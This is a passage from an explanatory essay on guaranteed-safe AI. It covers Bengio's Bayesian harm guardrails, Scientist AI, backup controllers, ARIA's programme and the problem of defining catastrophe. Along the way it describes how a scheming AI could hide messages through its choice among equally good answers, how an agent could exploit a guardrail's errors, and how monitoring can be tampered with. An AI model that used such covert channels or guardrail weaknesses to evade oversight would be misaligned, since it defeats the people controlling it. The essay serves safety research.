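Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns about their rewards. Their bandit has 10 arms, each with 10 yes-or-no features visible to the agent. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward, and the agent's observations include some random noise. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible lists, and the agent treats each as a theory with equal prior weight. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent seeks high rewards, so its goal conflicts with its safety.

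A guardrail checks each action before the agent takes it, and rejects the action if the estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit C. Bengio and colleagues compared four ways of making the estimate, over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps:

- The "cheating" guardrail knows the true theory. It almost eliminated deaths when C was small enough, but at C = 0.1 the agent died often. That isn't surprising, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of dying.
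- The averaging guardrail uses the weighted average over all theories. It had no deaths when C was small, but many when C was larger, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- The guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died and earned little.
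- The guardrail based on the rule for independent data was about as cautious as the previous one with a low α, even though the data weren't independent.

For intermediate values of α, the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 performed sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than simple averaging. This is a modest result for the stronger theorem, which also doesn't cover much of the range of α. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 90% guarantee needs α below about one in 10,000, where the guardrail is most cautious.

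A second test showed why a larger α is risky. The guardrail overestimated the danger of most actions, more often than the theorem requires. But when α was large, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Its good overall record came from the less dangerous actions.

The bandit problem is an easy test for the method because the computer can calculate the weights exactly, the true theory is always on the list, and the harm, an explosion, is clearly defined. The guardrail still either blocks nearly everything or loses its guarantee, which is a bad sign for harder problems.

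### Pessimistic agents and their mentors

Giving the agent a mentor to learn from can limit excessive caution. Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the bandit paper, had developed this idea with Marcus Hutter in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent keeps a set of plausible world models and chooses whatever would earn the most reward if the worst of them were true. A parameter sets how many models it considers. Because a pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, it can also hand a decision to the mentor, who might be human, and learn from what happens.

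Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. They also prove, given an assumption about the agent's set of models, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. For example, if no one has ever poisoned the town, such an agent probably won't be the first to do so. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to define harm.

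An AI system that never causes anything unprecedented avoids much of the argument about specifications, but it also can't produce a new kind of cure. Bengio and colleagues mention a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as a plausible way to limit overcaution in their own scheme. They leave open whether anyone can prove how much this would help.

### What has to be on the list

All these bounds on harm assume that the true theory is among the candidates. If every candidate theory of the water plant omits the second dosing station, the bound can be close to zero while households receive too much chlorine.

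The weights may also give no sign that the true theory is missing. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidate theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it does so 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the theories start out equally likely and heads gets 20 ahead by chance, the odds in favour of the first theory will be more than 3,000 to one. Bengio and colleagues prove that in cases like this the system will repeatedly become almost certain of one false theory and then of the other.

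The obvious remedy is to list more theories. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow any causal theory that can be written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, and give shorter theories more prior weight. Every known scientific model would then be on the list. But the bounds also depend on the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody can know without knowing which theory is true. With a finite list, one can get a conservative bound by using the smallest prior weight on it, but an infinite list has no smallest weight because the weights have to add up to 1.

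Long theories also start with very little weight. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a theory 100 bits long, or about a dozen characters of ordinary text, starts at about 10<sup>−30</sup>. This alone doesn't rule out learning that such a theory is true, because each observation multiplies the odds. If each one doubles the odds in favour of the truth, a little over a hundred will make up for the low prior.

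The serious difficulty comes from theories that agree with the truth about everything so far and differ only about an action that nobody has tried. An example is the true theory with the added exception "but this vaccine kills everyone who takes it". No existing data count against the exception, so only its length lowers the theory's weight. If the exception takes k bits to state, the theory containing it has 2<sup>−k</sup> times the weight of the true theory. For the safety guarantee to hold, α has to be smaller than the true theory's prior. Once the true theory holds most of the weight, the system therefore keeps every exception that takes fewer bits to state than the true theory itself. A complete theory of the world would be enormously long, so the system would veto almost any untried action. The designers could raise α to remove these exceptions, but they would lose the guarantee.

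In 2024, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They listed this first among their open problems.

Choosing δ adds to the difficulty. A δ of 0.1 leaves up to a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, which is too high for a catastrophe, but reducing δ to one in a million requires the system to account for much less plausible theories. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* asks whether anyone can enforce such conditions without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The worry is justified for at least the first condition, because knowing that a list includes the truth about how catastrophes happen would require much of the knowledge that critics of GS AI say is missing.

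Computing these bounds is also difficult. In the post announcing *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one co-author described the paper as maths plus some toy experiments, and expected readers to object that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. The co-author agreed, and said that Bengio's research agenda centres on this problem. A neural network would have to approximate the weights on the world models, and an agent could learn to propose actions that exploit the network's mistakes.

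### Whether a theory implies harm

The argument so far assumes that each theory comes with a probability of harm. In an online discussion of the GS AI proposal, one critic argued that nearly all the interesting work lies in obtaining that probability. A theory could predict every observation correctly and still consist of equations or network weights in which nobody can identify the people or tell whether they are harmed. The critic said that finding the relevant variables is the same problem as getting the reporter to answer honestly about the diamond in the vault. On this view, adding more weighted models does not help solve the problem, and a single good model would be enough once it was solved.

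A defender replied that defining harm and building a world model are both difficult, but that once people have done both, detecting whether an action leads to harm may be easy. They might build the model by hand with help from language models, so its variables would have clear meanings from the start. Or they could train a network to directly predict the quantities used in the definition of harm, such as whether a person is injured.

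The critic answered that people can train such a network only on cases they can label, and that the danger lies in how it behaves on other cases. The defender proposed using it only within the range of its training data, where there might be statistical guarantees. That is sensible but limits the network's use considerably, because the first step towards an unprecedented catastrophe is unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. The critic's argument seems stronger here. A participant in the discussion of *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* likewise concluded that the idea has to face the vault problem "head on".

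They also disagreed about whether the weights add much. The critic suspected that a Bayesian system built from neural networks would behave like an ordinary ensemble, in which several networks are trained separately and checked for agreement. The defender pointed out that networks are often confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs because they rely on one pattern and ignore others that fit equally well. In one well-known story, a network meant to distinguish types of tank learned to distinguish night from day instead. Small ensembles haven't helped much with this in practice, but keeping track of every pattern that fits might. The critic doubted that Bayesian methods would do better, and asked how a system that is cautious about a million models could ever act.

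The defender replied to that last question that one can be sure of part of a theory without being sure of all of it. Nobody can guess the floor plan of a randomly chosen building, but it almost certainly has a door. Bengio and colleagues also hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, comparable to the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. This might deal with many of the irrelevant differences between theories, but it wouldn't remove an exception that concerns the danger itself.

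Bengio and colleagues give an example of how data can fail to determine what counts as harm. Under one theory, harm occurs when people are hurt, and under another, it occurs when the monitoring system records that people are hurt. As long as the monitoring works, the two theories make identical predictions, so their relative weights never change. If the monitoring fails, the records will favour the second theory, which is wrong.

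They suggest acting before that happens. If α is small enough, both theories will very probably stay on the plausible list until the first failure. If the first theory also treats tampering with the monitors as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. An advantage of this method is that nobody needs to know which theory is right, although somebody must have put a theory with the right idea of harm on the list.

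### Scientist AI

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Its main project is Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without acting in it. Bengio and others had set out the design earlier that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories to explain the data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both track their uncertainty. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and wants to increase intelligence while limiting goals and the means to act. Its immediate aim, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

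The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is LawZero's formal safety case for the Predictor, the part that makes the predictions. Developers would train it to estimate the probability of any statement in ordinary language, given a fixed collection of data. The data keep claims separate from facts. If a guard has written that the diamond is in the vault, the data include only the fact that the guard wrote this. The Predictor must treat "the diamond is in the vault" as a separate statement, which may or may not be true and may help explain what the guard wrote. A user could ask about the diamond itself rather than what a person would say about it.

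The design by Bengio and colleagues directly tries to answer the objection about harm, since it would treat "people are injured" as one more statement with a probability. But this works only if the Predictor correctly interprets the intended meaning of statements whose truth nobody ever observes. They list this as an assumption, support it with informal arguments and propose tests. They say that their design only partly solves the vault problem.

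Unlike the earlier guardrails, the one in this paper uses the Predictor's single estimate of the probability of harm, which is meant to approximate the average over all theories. In the example with theories A, B and C, that would be 1.2% rather than 90%. The guardrail compares this estimate with the probability of harm if the system gives no answer, and withholds the answer if answering raises the odds of harm by too large a factor. If the risk would otherwise have been 0.01%, the odds rise about 118-fold, and a strict guardrail would still withhold the answer. But the protection now comes from the choice of threshold, and no theorem connects the estimate to the true probability of harm.

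Instead, the paper's main theorem is about whether training will produce a Predictor that is dangerous because its answers have drifted from the honest average in a harmful direction. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that a Scientist AI would suffer from the same alignment failures as an agent, and this theorem addresses that kind of concern. It sorts Predictors into bands according to how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and let C be the most that training can multiply the share in any band. Then

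P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the bound's usefulness depends on whether C and R are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If the misjudgements were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

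The paper says that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If the Predictor has one mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anybody, it could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. The probability would then be much closer to 1% than to 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The paper also acknowledges that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't show that R is small.

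Even if both numbers are tiny, the safety case measures danger relative to the honest average, not the real world. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a perfectly honest Predictor will miss it, and the theorem will still class that Predictor as safe. The designers also have to choose the harmful event, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question that they do not resolve, although they expect the Predictor to allow for several readings of an ambiguous description. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges some of these limits, describing the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes.

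The paper reports no experiments. LawZero has published experiments on other questions. In one, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect and locate disturbances to their own internal activity. That result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is being trained, but not to how well anyone can bound harm.

Bengio now believes that developers can turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to the summary of a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin. The summary also mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late because other AI systems are advancing so quickly.

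An agent would also make many decisions, and the guardrail checks them one at a time. Suppose it allows any action that raises the odds of harm by no more than 1%. If the increases compound, 1,000 such actions could multiply the odds by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers could add up in this way, so their safety case needs a separate assumption that the total risk over the whole period of use stays below a limit. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the system's answers, which is easiest when the system answers a limited number of questions and then stops.

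## The case for restricting tasks, time horizons and outputs

Another reply to the critics is to let AI do less, for example by having a system answer a limited number of questions and then stop. If a system can only balance an electricity grid, or act for an hour, or choose from a fixed list of outputs, it has fewer ways to cause harm, and the world model can leave out whatever the system can't affect. Advocates of GS AI propose restricting the domain a system works in, how long it acts before a new check, the states it may enter, and what it may output. Each restriction makes the verifier's task smaller, but somebody still has to know that it blocks the ways the system could cause harm.

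### Well-understood domains

When Dalrymple planned the ARIA programme, he listed criteria for choosing where to try a gatekeeper first. The domain should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in the starting conditions don't make the forecast useless. Ideally, the only remaining difficulty would be a large number of components. He also wanted problems that come in many sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods, and that people already handle in some way, so that the results could be compared with current practice.

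His early candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating radio channels in mobile networks. Ammann's list is similar, covering control and management problems in grids, supply chains, and research and development. She excludes chatbots, chaotic systems and problems that depend on what particular people do, and she also limits how capable the AI may be. It should not be able to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, presumably because a world model built from known science wouldn't cover them.

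A grid fits these criteria well. Engineers know the equations for power flow, and variations in demand across millions of customers mostly average out. Some of the programme's other candidates fit badly. Weather is highly sensitive to starting conditions, and the course of an epidemic depends on how frightened people are. The second version of the ARIA thesis, from May 2026, treats climate, epidemics and the economy as subjects for scientific modelling, no longer with the goal of certified autonomy. This may involve "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency", though a consistent model of an epidemic can still be inaccurate.

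Another problem is that the criteria pick out domains that people can model, but don't show that a system's effects will stay inside the domain. Research planning is on both lists, but a research plan seems closer to a chatbot's advice than to a setting on a generator. It is a long text that people read and act on, and it might include instructions to build something dangerous.

One reader of Ammann's essay asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain under restrictions like these. Dalrymple had set a rough target of more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. He thought rival developers might agree to use advanced AI only with quantitative guarantees if the research yielded that much along the way and took less than 15 years. No one knows whether work on grids, supply chains and clinical trials would reach 5%.

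### Short time horizons

The bound that Dalrymple and colleagues give for an imperfect model, (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, also shows why deadlines help. With ε as the model's highest chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability of safety over n steps is:

| Number of steps | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 36.8% |

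Over 1,000 steps, a model that errs once in a thousand steps guarantees only about a 37% probability of safety, while one that errs once in ten thousand guarantees about 90%. Cutting the number of steps by a factor of ten does as much good as making the model ten times as reliable, and it is usually much easier. (These are lower bounds. An error in the model need not lead to harm.)

The gain disappears if somebody keeps restarting the system. A hundred runs of 10 steps are still 1,000 steps, and the combined guarantee is back to 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose verifying the system again at the end of each period, and having it shut down or switch to a safe mode if verification fails. Between periods, engineers can measure the state of the world, so the next proof starts from current measurements instead of an old prediction.

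This can make a great difference at the water plant. Suppose the flow can rise or fall by at most 2 L/s each second, the meter reads 100 L/s, and the water must contain between 1 and 4 mg/L of chlorine. Five seconds later, the flow must be between 90 and 110 L/s, and any fixed dose from 110 to 360 mg/s will work. After 30 seconds, the flow could be anywhere from 40 to 160 L/s, and only a dose of exactly 160 mg/s is sure to satisfy both limits. No fixed dose is guaranteed to work for 31 seconds. Ammann points out that shorter periods give the verifier less time to approve the next plan.

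New readings correct mistakes about the current state of the world, but they don't add a missing cause to the model. If the modellers left out the second dosing station, every run repeats the same mistake, and ε was never small.

A specification with a deadline can also miss harm that happens just after it. If a car is ten metres from a wall and driving towards it at full speed when the deadline arrives, it hasn't hit anything yet, so a proof that only covers the time before the deadline counts it as safe. The specification has to restrict the state of the world the system leaves at the deadline as well as what happens before then.

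### Backup controllers

Control engineers have a standard way to use an unverified controller safely, called the simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how the unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor switches to a verified backup when it detects an imminent safety violation. The hard part is proving in advance that the backup is safe.

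Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement. In their version neither controller needs a proof, and each step goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and is meant to end somewhere safe.
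3. A decision module checks the sequence against a model of the machine. If it passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it had already stored.

The machine provably stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The proof is a short induction. The module always holds an escape plan that has passed the check, and replaces it only with another that has passed. In a simulation, neural networks steered a group of F-16 aircraft across a circle, and two collided. With the decision module in place, 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like a roundabout.

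Ammann cites this design as a way to make guarantees easier. The verifier only has to show that the system will still be in a recoverable state a couple of steps ahead, from which the backup can take over. It doesn't have to show that the advanced AI will always behave safely. She adds that nobody then needs to specify a holistic notion of safety.

That last claim is too generous, because calling a command recoverable is itself a claim about outcomes over an unlimited future. Mehmood and colleagues define a command as recoverable if, for every disturbance the model allows, it leads to a state from which some sequence of commands keeps the machine in admissible states at every later step. Admissible states are those that satisfy all the operating constraints, including the safety properties, so someone must already have written a safety specification.

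A car shows how a short check can contain such a claim. If it travels at v metres per second and its brakes slow it by b metres per second every second, it needs

v² / 2b

metres to stop. At 20 m/s on a dry road, where b might be 8, that is 25 metres. On ice, where b might be 2, it is 100 metres. A verifier that runs every tenth of a second only has to confirm that enough room will remain after the next 2 metres, which takes almost no computation. But a gap of 40 metres is recoverable on the dry road and not on the ice, so the verifier has to know about the road. It also has to know that nobody will step into the gap.

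Mehmood and colleagues say their method assumes an accurate model of the system, which they don't consider too demanding because conventional control theory assumes it too. The assumption is reasonable for aircraft. The method also needs a state that is safe to remain in, such as a car parked at the roadside, a drone on the ground, or aircraft flying in separate circles until a human intervenes. A power grid has no such state, since switching it off is one of the disasters the controller is meant to prevent. And once people have read a persuasive message or caught a virus, no backup controller can undo the effect. A careful gatekeeper would treat every output of that kind as unrecoverable and block it, so it would have to block everything a chatbot writes.

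### One correct answer

Restricting the outputs themselves avoids some of this. A scheming AI system could hide a message in its choice among equally good answers, a technique called steganography. Imagine that it assigns 20 identical vans to 20 delivery routes. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, equally good assignments, so the choice can carry

log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits

which, at one bit per letter, is enough for a short sentence. Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that the solution is correct and another that it is the only one. The system can then either give the answer or decline to, which conveys at most one bit. In the van example, the engineers could number the vans and ask for the assignment that comes first in numerical order. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would accept an upper limit on the number of bits.

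Uniqueness can be much harder to prove than correctness. A verifier can confirm that a timetable meets every deadline by reading through it, but has to rule out every other timetable to confirm that it is the only one that does. The one-bit limit applies to each question separately and assumes that the system can't choose when to answer. A system that can answer in any one of 1,000 seconds can convey about 10 more bits through its timing.

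This restriction removes the system's influence over the answer, but the answer can still be harmful, so someone has to know that the question is safe to answer. If researchers ask for the molecule that binds most tightly to some receptor, the one correct answer may be a poison, and proving that it is unique doesn't show that it is safe. The restriction also doesn't correct mistakes in the world model. If the model of a grid overstates how much power one line can carry, the cheapest schedule in the model may overload that line, even if the AI computes it honestly.

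### Machines that can't do certain things

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building restrictions into physical machines. Their "provably compliant hardware" carries out an action only after checking it against a formal rule. Examples include a lock that opens only with the correct key and a processor that runs only software carrying a proof that it meets its specification. Other processors would stop working after an expiry date, outside a permitted area, or when a regulator stopped supplying digital tokens. A DNA synthesiser built this way could enforce the list of permitted sequences that Omohundro defends.

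They recommend starting with requirements that are easy to write down, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, before moving on to harder ones such as "don't drive humanity extinct". Much work remains on the easy ones. They report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000.

In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses "provably safe" to mean that the laws of physics make harm impossible, however clever the AI system is. Proving that a machine makes only the products on a fixed list doesn't require a model of biology, but it does require a model of the machine and of anyone who might attack it. A processor that checks its location relies on satellite signals, which an attacker may be able to fake. Tegmark and Omohundro list several unsolved problems of this kind, such as detecting every physically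 possible attempt to tamper with a device and bounding how far the device can depart from its mathematical description. They mention an attack in which somebody hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which gives the attacker access to the chip once it is full.

These problems look hard but finite, and of all the restrictions this one seems to need the smallest world model. However, the paper goes beyond this restriction when it describes systems that would release only biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans", which would again require a model of human biology.

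Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. Gödel's completeness theorem says that any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find it. This inference holds for a computer with finitely many states and a complete description, but not for a property of the world, because the axioms describe the world only in part. The lack of a proof then shows only that the axioms allow a violation. A town's pipes may be sound even though the engineers' axioms don't rule out a burst. Critics can therefore say that nobody can prove the absence of catastrophe without implying that a catastrophe will happen.

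### Whether narrow guarantees add up

Now suppose these restrictions succeed, and every AI system in use has a narrow guarantee: R₁ for the grid, R₂ for the water supply, and so on up to R<sub>k</sub>. To conclude that AI will not cause a catastrophe, somebody still has to show that

E, R₁, R₂, …, R<sub>k</sub> ⊢ no catastrophe

where E, as in Jackson's notation, stands for facts about the environment. This is an outcome-level claim, and E has to rule out every route to catastrophe that the narrow guarantees leave open. Restricting the systems makes each R easier to prove, but it doesn't provide E.

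E has to deal with slow damage, among other things. Imagine that an AI system manages a region's wells and must prove each day that every tap will have water until midnight. The water table falls by one centimetre a day. After ten years it has fallen by more than 36 metres and the wells are dry, although all 3,650 proofs were valid. A requirement that each day's plan leave the wells in a recoverable state would have prevented this, but only if the world model included the water table.

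Separately verified systems can also break each other's assumptions. Suppose a power grid's safety guarantee depends on demand never rising by more than 50 megawatts in a minute. Another system charges 10,000 electric vans overnight, with a proof that all will be full by morning at the lowest possible cost. When the electricity price drops at midnight, this system switches on every charger at once. At 7 kilowatts each, the vans add 70 megawatts, so the grid's guarantee no longer applies.

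Dalrymple gave milder examples in the original thesis. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and a new vaccine changes the course of an epidemic, so he wanted models of different domains to fit together. That is the right response, but each link enlarges the model, and with enough links it would cover almost everything, which the restrictions were supposed to prevent.

Engineers can combine guarantees by dividing a requirement on the whole system into obligations on its parts and verifying each part separately, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe. One obstacle is that many AI components have no formal specification, although researchers have proposed ways of inferring one automatically. The method suits a car, whose designers know every component, but nobody knows every component of an economy. Tegmark and Omohundro say that verification has to cover the integration of critical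 systems as well as each system alone.

Small risks also add up. If 10,000 systems are each guaranteed to have at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the guarantees together show only that the chance of any of them causing one is at most 1% per year. Most people would find that unacceptable, even though each guarantee looks strong on its own.

The largest gap in the case for restricting AI is that some systems may remain unrestricted. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its weights leaked within a week. They propose a worldwide standard under which all powerful hardware runs only software with a proof of compliance. The standard would have to bind every manufacturer, and someone would have to deal with the chips people already own. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that solving the technical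 problems is not enough if the world doesn't adopt the solutions.

Ammann argues that narrow applications could still reduce risk considerably, though she doesn't claim that GS AI would address every risk from AI. If power grids, water systems and hospitals ran on software that nobody could break into, rogue people and rogue AI systems would have fewer ways to do serious damage, and society would be better prepared for whatever came next. One workflow could also produce many narrow applications, so the method might be general even if each product is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that verified cybersecurity, geofencing and remote kill switches would be worth having even if their most ambitious proposals fail.

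The critics' argument is about proving that there will be no catastrophe, so it doesn't apply to this reply. Hardened infrastructure can make a catastrophe less likely without such a proof. But accepting this reply means giving up the certified number for the risk. How much safer the world becomes depends on what attackers do when one route is blocked, and people have to estimate that using ordinary judgment rather than proof.

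### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme, the leading one in the field, has moved in this direction. It originally aimed to show that a gatekeeper could be a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI. As part of this, ARIA planned to give £18 million of the programme's £59 million to a single organisation that would run all its machine-learning research, with applications due by 1 October 2025.

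ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected all the applicants. When he mentioned this, a colleague asked why they didn't just stop. The interview describes conviction in the programme's vision as "unchanged". His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control rely on.

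In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that the £18 million was moved to verification tools because of the speed of AI progress. She also thinks an international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A call for proposals that month offered £20 million. Teams build and verify software for six weeks, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone uses the eighth week to review the results and choose a new target.

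ARIA argues for beginning there because "pure cyber" attacks, which consist of "sending bits through wires", have a bounded set of routes that can in principle be fully described. An attacker wins by finding an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. If a proof confines the program to its intended behaviour, no such input exists. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter about the call, Ammann gives an example of a clean specification, one that mentions only a file and a program. A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

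Verified code is also attractive because language models could reduce the labour it requires. People needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf language models produced verified code for 27% to 82% of the tasks, depending on the programming language.

Even here, the call excludes attacks that deceive staff, exploit badly configured systems, corrupt suppliers or measure physical side effects such as a chip's power consumption. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the total cost of attacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the cost. The world model is not always ready either. A processor's behaviour is often defined only in a prose manual hundreds of pages long, whose ambiguities emerge when two manufacturers read it differently. ARIA funds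 the attacking team because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may miss a real route of attack. Ammann's letter says that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

ARIA's change of course does not settle whether the critics were right. Neither of its stated reasons is that someone tried and failed to build a good enough world model, and the plan still includes later work on energy, transport and medical devices. But the programme has not yet achieved its original goal of demonstrating a gatekeeper that runs a physical system of real economic importance with a quantitative guarantee. It has started where the world model is smallest, which would be expected if the critics were right about where the difficulty lies, but would be a sensible first step even if they were wrong.

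Losing hope of an international agreement matters more to the original aim. If everyone deployed powerful AI only through gatekeepers, the problem of unrestricted systems would largely disappear. Without an agreement, the guarantees cover only those who choose to use them, and the programme has to prepare the rest of society for AI without them. In December 2026, ARIA still listed the machine-learning track as cancelled on its funding page and invited new proposals in cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its thesis leaves open how quickly AI-assisted proof will spread from software to other engineering.

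## Whether ruling out catastrophe requires knowledge of human values

A gatekeeper for one task can enforce a limit such as 4 mg/L, but a gatekeeper for AI in general has to rule out catastrophe, which someone must first define. Dalrymple thinks this is much easier than specifying everything people want. He compares it to protecting someone's hearing, which requires keeping the sound below 80 decibels but no understanding of music. On this view, catastrophe is a coarse category, and people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that it includes the death of billions. Opponents reply that the line between catastrophe and acceptable change depends on values, and that an AI system searching for plans will find the places where the line is badly drawn.

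### A sequence of specifications

One way to test the claim is to write a coarse specification, look for a terrible world that satisfies it, and add a clause to exclude that world.

| Clause added | New variables in the world model | A world that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least eight billion people are alive in 2100 | Births, deaths and their causes | Everyone is in prison |
| Everyone can move about freely | Where people could go, and what would stop them if they tried | Everyone stays indoors because an AI system has told them, falsely, that the air is poisonous |
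| No AI system deceives people about anything important | What people believe, why they believe it, and whether it is true | An AI system truthfully announces that it is in charge and that nobody can remove it |
| People can replace whoever governs them | Laws, elections, armies, and what would happen if a majority wanted a change | People could vote for a change, but a drug in the water keeps them from ever wanting one |
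| No AI system changes what people want by means they would object to | What people want, how they came to want it, and what they would otherwise have wanted | People are free, well informed and desperately poor |

The clauses also forbid too much, and the exceptions they need depend on human values at least as much as the clauses do. If couples choose to have fewer children, the population could drop below eight billion without harming anyone. Freedom of movement needs exceptions for convicted murderers, people in quarantine and young children, and the clause about deception needs one for surprise parties. Teachers, advertisers and friends all change what people want, and a specification that separates acceptable ways of doing this from unacceptable ones already contains a good deal of ethics.

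Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe a list of prohibitions for an AI. It begins by telling the AI not to kill anyone or inadvertently cause their deaths, then covers imprisonment and the loss of happiness, perceived liberty or free will. They say the list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful, because a more powerful system can influence more of the world. For example, a program that schedules hospital appointments doesn't need a rule against drugging the water supply, because it has no way to do that.

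Whether the list ends early depends partly on what one calls a catastrophe. Someone who cares only about extinction can stop at the first clause and choose a smaller number, but someone who thinks universal imprisonment would be about as bad has to continue. Dalrymple's side is counting on people with very different values agreeing on where to stop. They might, but they would still be using their values to decide. Nobody has proved either that the list must end or that it can't.

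The kind of variable each clause introduces matters more to the verifier than the number of clauses. The first clause is about bodies, but the third requires the world model to include what people believe and why. Critics of GS AI say nobody can model this kind of psychology. So a gatekeeper might be unable to verify the third clause, even if everyone agreed that three clauses were enough.

### Limiting change instead of harm

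Armstrong and Levinstein's alternative is to stop listing bad changes and limit change as such. Their AI has the utility function

U = u − μR

where u rewards it for its task, R is a penalty for its impact on the world, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by doing its task enormously well.

To define R, they compare the world in which somebody switches the AI on (X) with the world in which the AI never comes on (¬X). The switch works by a signal that has a tiny chance of failing, so that both cases are possible. The designers then choose millions or billions of varied facts about the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If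 V<sub>w</sub> is the list of values these variables take in world w, one possible penalty is

R = max<sub>w</sub> |P(V<sub>w</sub> | X) − P(V<sub>w</sub> | ¬X)|

If the only variable were whether the Shanghai exchange closes higher than the day before, and the AI raised the probability from 50% to 53%, R would be 0.03. The hope is that nobody can take over the world without changing at least some of a billion such variables.

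Using probabilities also deals with accidental effects. Suppose the AI serves breakfast to a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and so swings a very close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted its direction, so the probabilities barely change and the breakfast counts as low impact.

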